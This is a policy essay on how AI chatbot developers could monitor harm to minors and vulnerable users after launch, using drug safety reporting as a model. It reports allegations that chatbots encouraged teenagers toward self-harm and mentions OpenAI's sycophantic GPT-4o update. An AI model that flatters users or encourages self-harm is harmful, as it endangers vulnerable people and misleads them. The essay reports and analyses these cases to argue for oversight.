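Companies choose what goes into most of these reviews. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that they have a commercial interest in testing whether a product is ready to launch and less interest in finding harms that appear slowly and are hard to trace to the product. Regulators and courts can ask for things a company would not have volunteered.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. Among other things, it asked how they test and monitor for harm before and after launch, and how they enforce age limits. The Commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so receiving an order is not evidence of wrongdoing. An earlier study under the same power, on social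 media and video streaming, began in December 2020 and led to a public report in September 2024. A developer whose users can change within one school term can't wait that long for outside findings.

Lawsuits can produce more specific evidence, but much of it remains disputed. Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI in August 2025, allege that its moderation software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. If so, the company had an indicator but no effective response to it. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says it directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The California State Senate's announcement of Adam's Law gives the family's side of the case, describing his death as following "coaching by ChatGPT".

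The Judiciary Committee's analysis has the same problem. It reports that a Texas teenager with autism lost 20 pounds and withdrew from his family after a chatbot encouraged him to harm himself. It cites a news report about a lawsuit, so this too is an allegation. A developer can use such a case to add a hazard to its list without deciding whether the account is true, but shouldn't count it when calculating a harm rate.

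Many lawsuits end before a court decides what happened. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Florida mother's lawsuit and several others. Settlements may compensate families, but they do not establish whether the chatbot caused the harm or what the company knew about its young users.

Internal documents are often more informative than the complaints. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the state filed emails in which Meta's child safety staff objected to romantic AI companions. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively. A few emails can show that someone raised a concern, but not how the company weighed it against other advice. Minutes like those from the invented review would show this better because they record the evidence, the decision and the dissent together.

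### What medicine's safety reports include

*The Watchtower Imperative* describes medicine monitoring as the closest precedent for tracking harms that build up across different groups of people. Drug companies write periodic reports under the international guideline ICH E2C. In the European Union, the standard schedule for a new drug is a report every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and then every three years.

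Each report estimates how many people have taken the drug, both since launch and since the last report. Companies rarely know the exact number, so they often estimate it from sales. If a company sells 90 million tablets and patients take one a day, that is about 247,000 patient-years of use. Where it has the data, the company breaks the estimate down by age, sex and region. The report also covers groups that trials often leave out, such as children, older people and pregnant women, and describes any use outside the approved purposes.

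In the report, the company then has to state what it still doesn't know, such as whether the drug is safe in pregnancy. A developer could copy this requirement almost unchanged by listing in its safety case the groups that use the assistant but for which it has no test results, such as people with dementia or speakers of Tamil. At each review, the developer would have to shorten the list or explain why it hadn't.

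An AI developer can count its users more easily than a drug maker can, because it sees how many accounts are active each week, but it has more trouble describing them. A doctor usually knows a patient's age and whether she is pregnant, and can report a suspected side effect, but no one has that role for a chatbot's users. AI assistants also change faster than drugs, since a tablet has the same ingredients for years while an assistant may get a new model every few months. A developer therefore has to record which version each person was using before it can combine reports.

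To account for deaths and illnesses that would have happened anyway, medical analysts also compare the number of cases among people taking a drug with the number they would expect in a similar group. Suppose that 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year in the countries where the invented assistant operates. Its 1.4 million teenage users would include about 70 such deaths a year even if it had no effect on them. Learning of 20 deaths would therefore not show that the assistant was dangerous, nor would it show that the assistant was protective, since the developer would never hear about most of the deaths. The comparison requires fairly complete records of who died. AI developers don't have these, so for now they need to examine the conversations in each case they learn about.

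### The 9% figure for AI health tools

Regulated medical AI seems to have a poor record after launch, although it might appear to be a better model than medicines. Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to *The Watchtower Imperative*, which cites a 2026 paper by Dolin and colleagues.

A 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues of 692 AI medical devices approved by the FDA found that 9.0% of the approval documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after launch. A company could have a monitoring plan without such a study, or monitor its device without mentioning it in those documents, so the figure is better evidence of poor public reporting than of how many companies do no monitoring. The review also found that 81.6% of the documents did not report study participants' ages, so an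 outsider couldn't tell whether the patients now using those devices resembled the ones in the tests.

### What developers publish about their users

OpenAI publishes more than its competitors about who uses its assistant, but its regular figures leave out declared minors and users in distress. Anthropic has published studies that detail what people discuss with Claude but include much less about who those people are. European law has made some companies disclose their total number of users, without a breakdown by age or vulnerability.

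No developer appears to have published a safety case that it revised because its users had changed. OpenAI came closest after its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, when it acknowledged a change in use and added new tests. But it did not publish the claims it had relied on or explain which had failed, so outsiders cannot check whether the new tests fixed the flaws in its argument.

### Reasons for secrecy

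The most common reason companies keep this information private is commercial. California's legislators made the full audit reports confidential to protect companies' proprietary information, and competitors would like to know which age groups or countries are growing fastest. A developer can make the data less useful to them by publishing it late and in broad bands. For example, knowing that between 10% and 15% of users were minors three months ago is of limited use to a rival, but it is enough for a researcher to see that an assumption of 2% has failed.

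Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold figures when groups are small. A table of distressed 13-year-olds in one small town could help someone identify them. National percentages carry much less risk, and a developer can leave out any group with only a few hundred people.

A company may also worry that describing its safeguards will help people evade them. This is a good reason to withhold the signals that its age-prediction software uses, but not the software's error rates, because a teenager who knows that it misses 12% of minors still doesn't know how to evade it.

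The company's lawyers may worry most about legal liability. Minutes recording that the harm rate for minors exceeded its limit could help a family suing the developer. Signatories to the EU Code agree that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't stop an American court from considering the facts in the report. The minutes could also help the developer by showing that it acted the next day. A company that stops keeping records loses that defence, and its staff will find it harder to learn what went wrong.

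Outside checks cost companies money and also require them to share confidential information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that trade associations called SB 1119 overly prescriptive and burdensome, and that one group said it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The bill's revenue exemption from audits addresses that complaint, but it depends on company size rather than risk to children. Requiring small operators to publish a one-page summary would cost them much less than an audit. The summary could give the approximate share of users who are minors, the date of the last risk assessment and a list of user groups the company's testing has not covered.

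The EU Code requires developers to give independent evaluators adequate free access to their most capable models after launch, unless a model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Developers can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Evaluators could use this access to test how a model treats simulated teenagers or users writing in Hindi, but they would still need the developer's figures to know how many real users belong to those groups.
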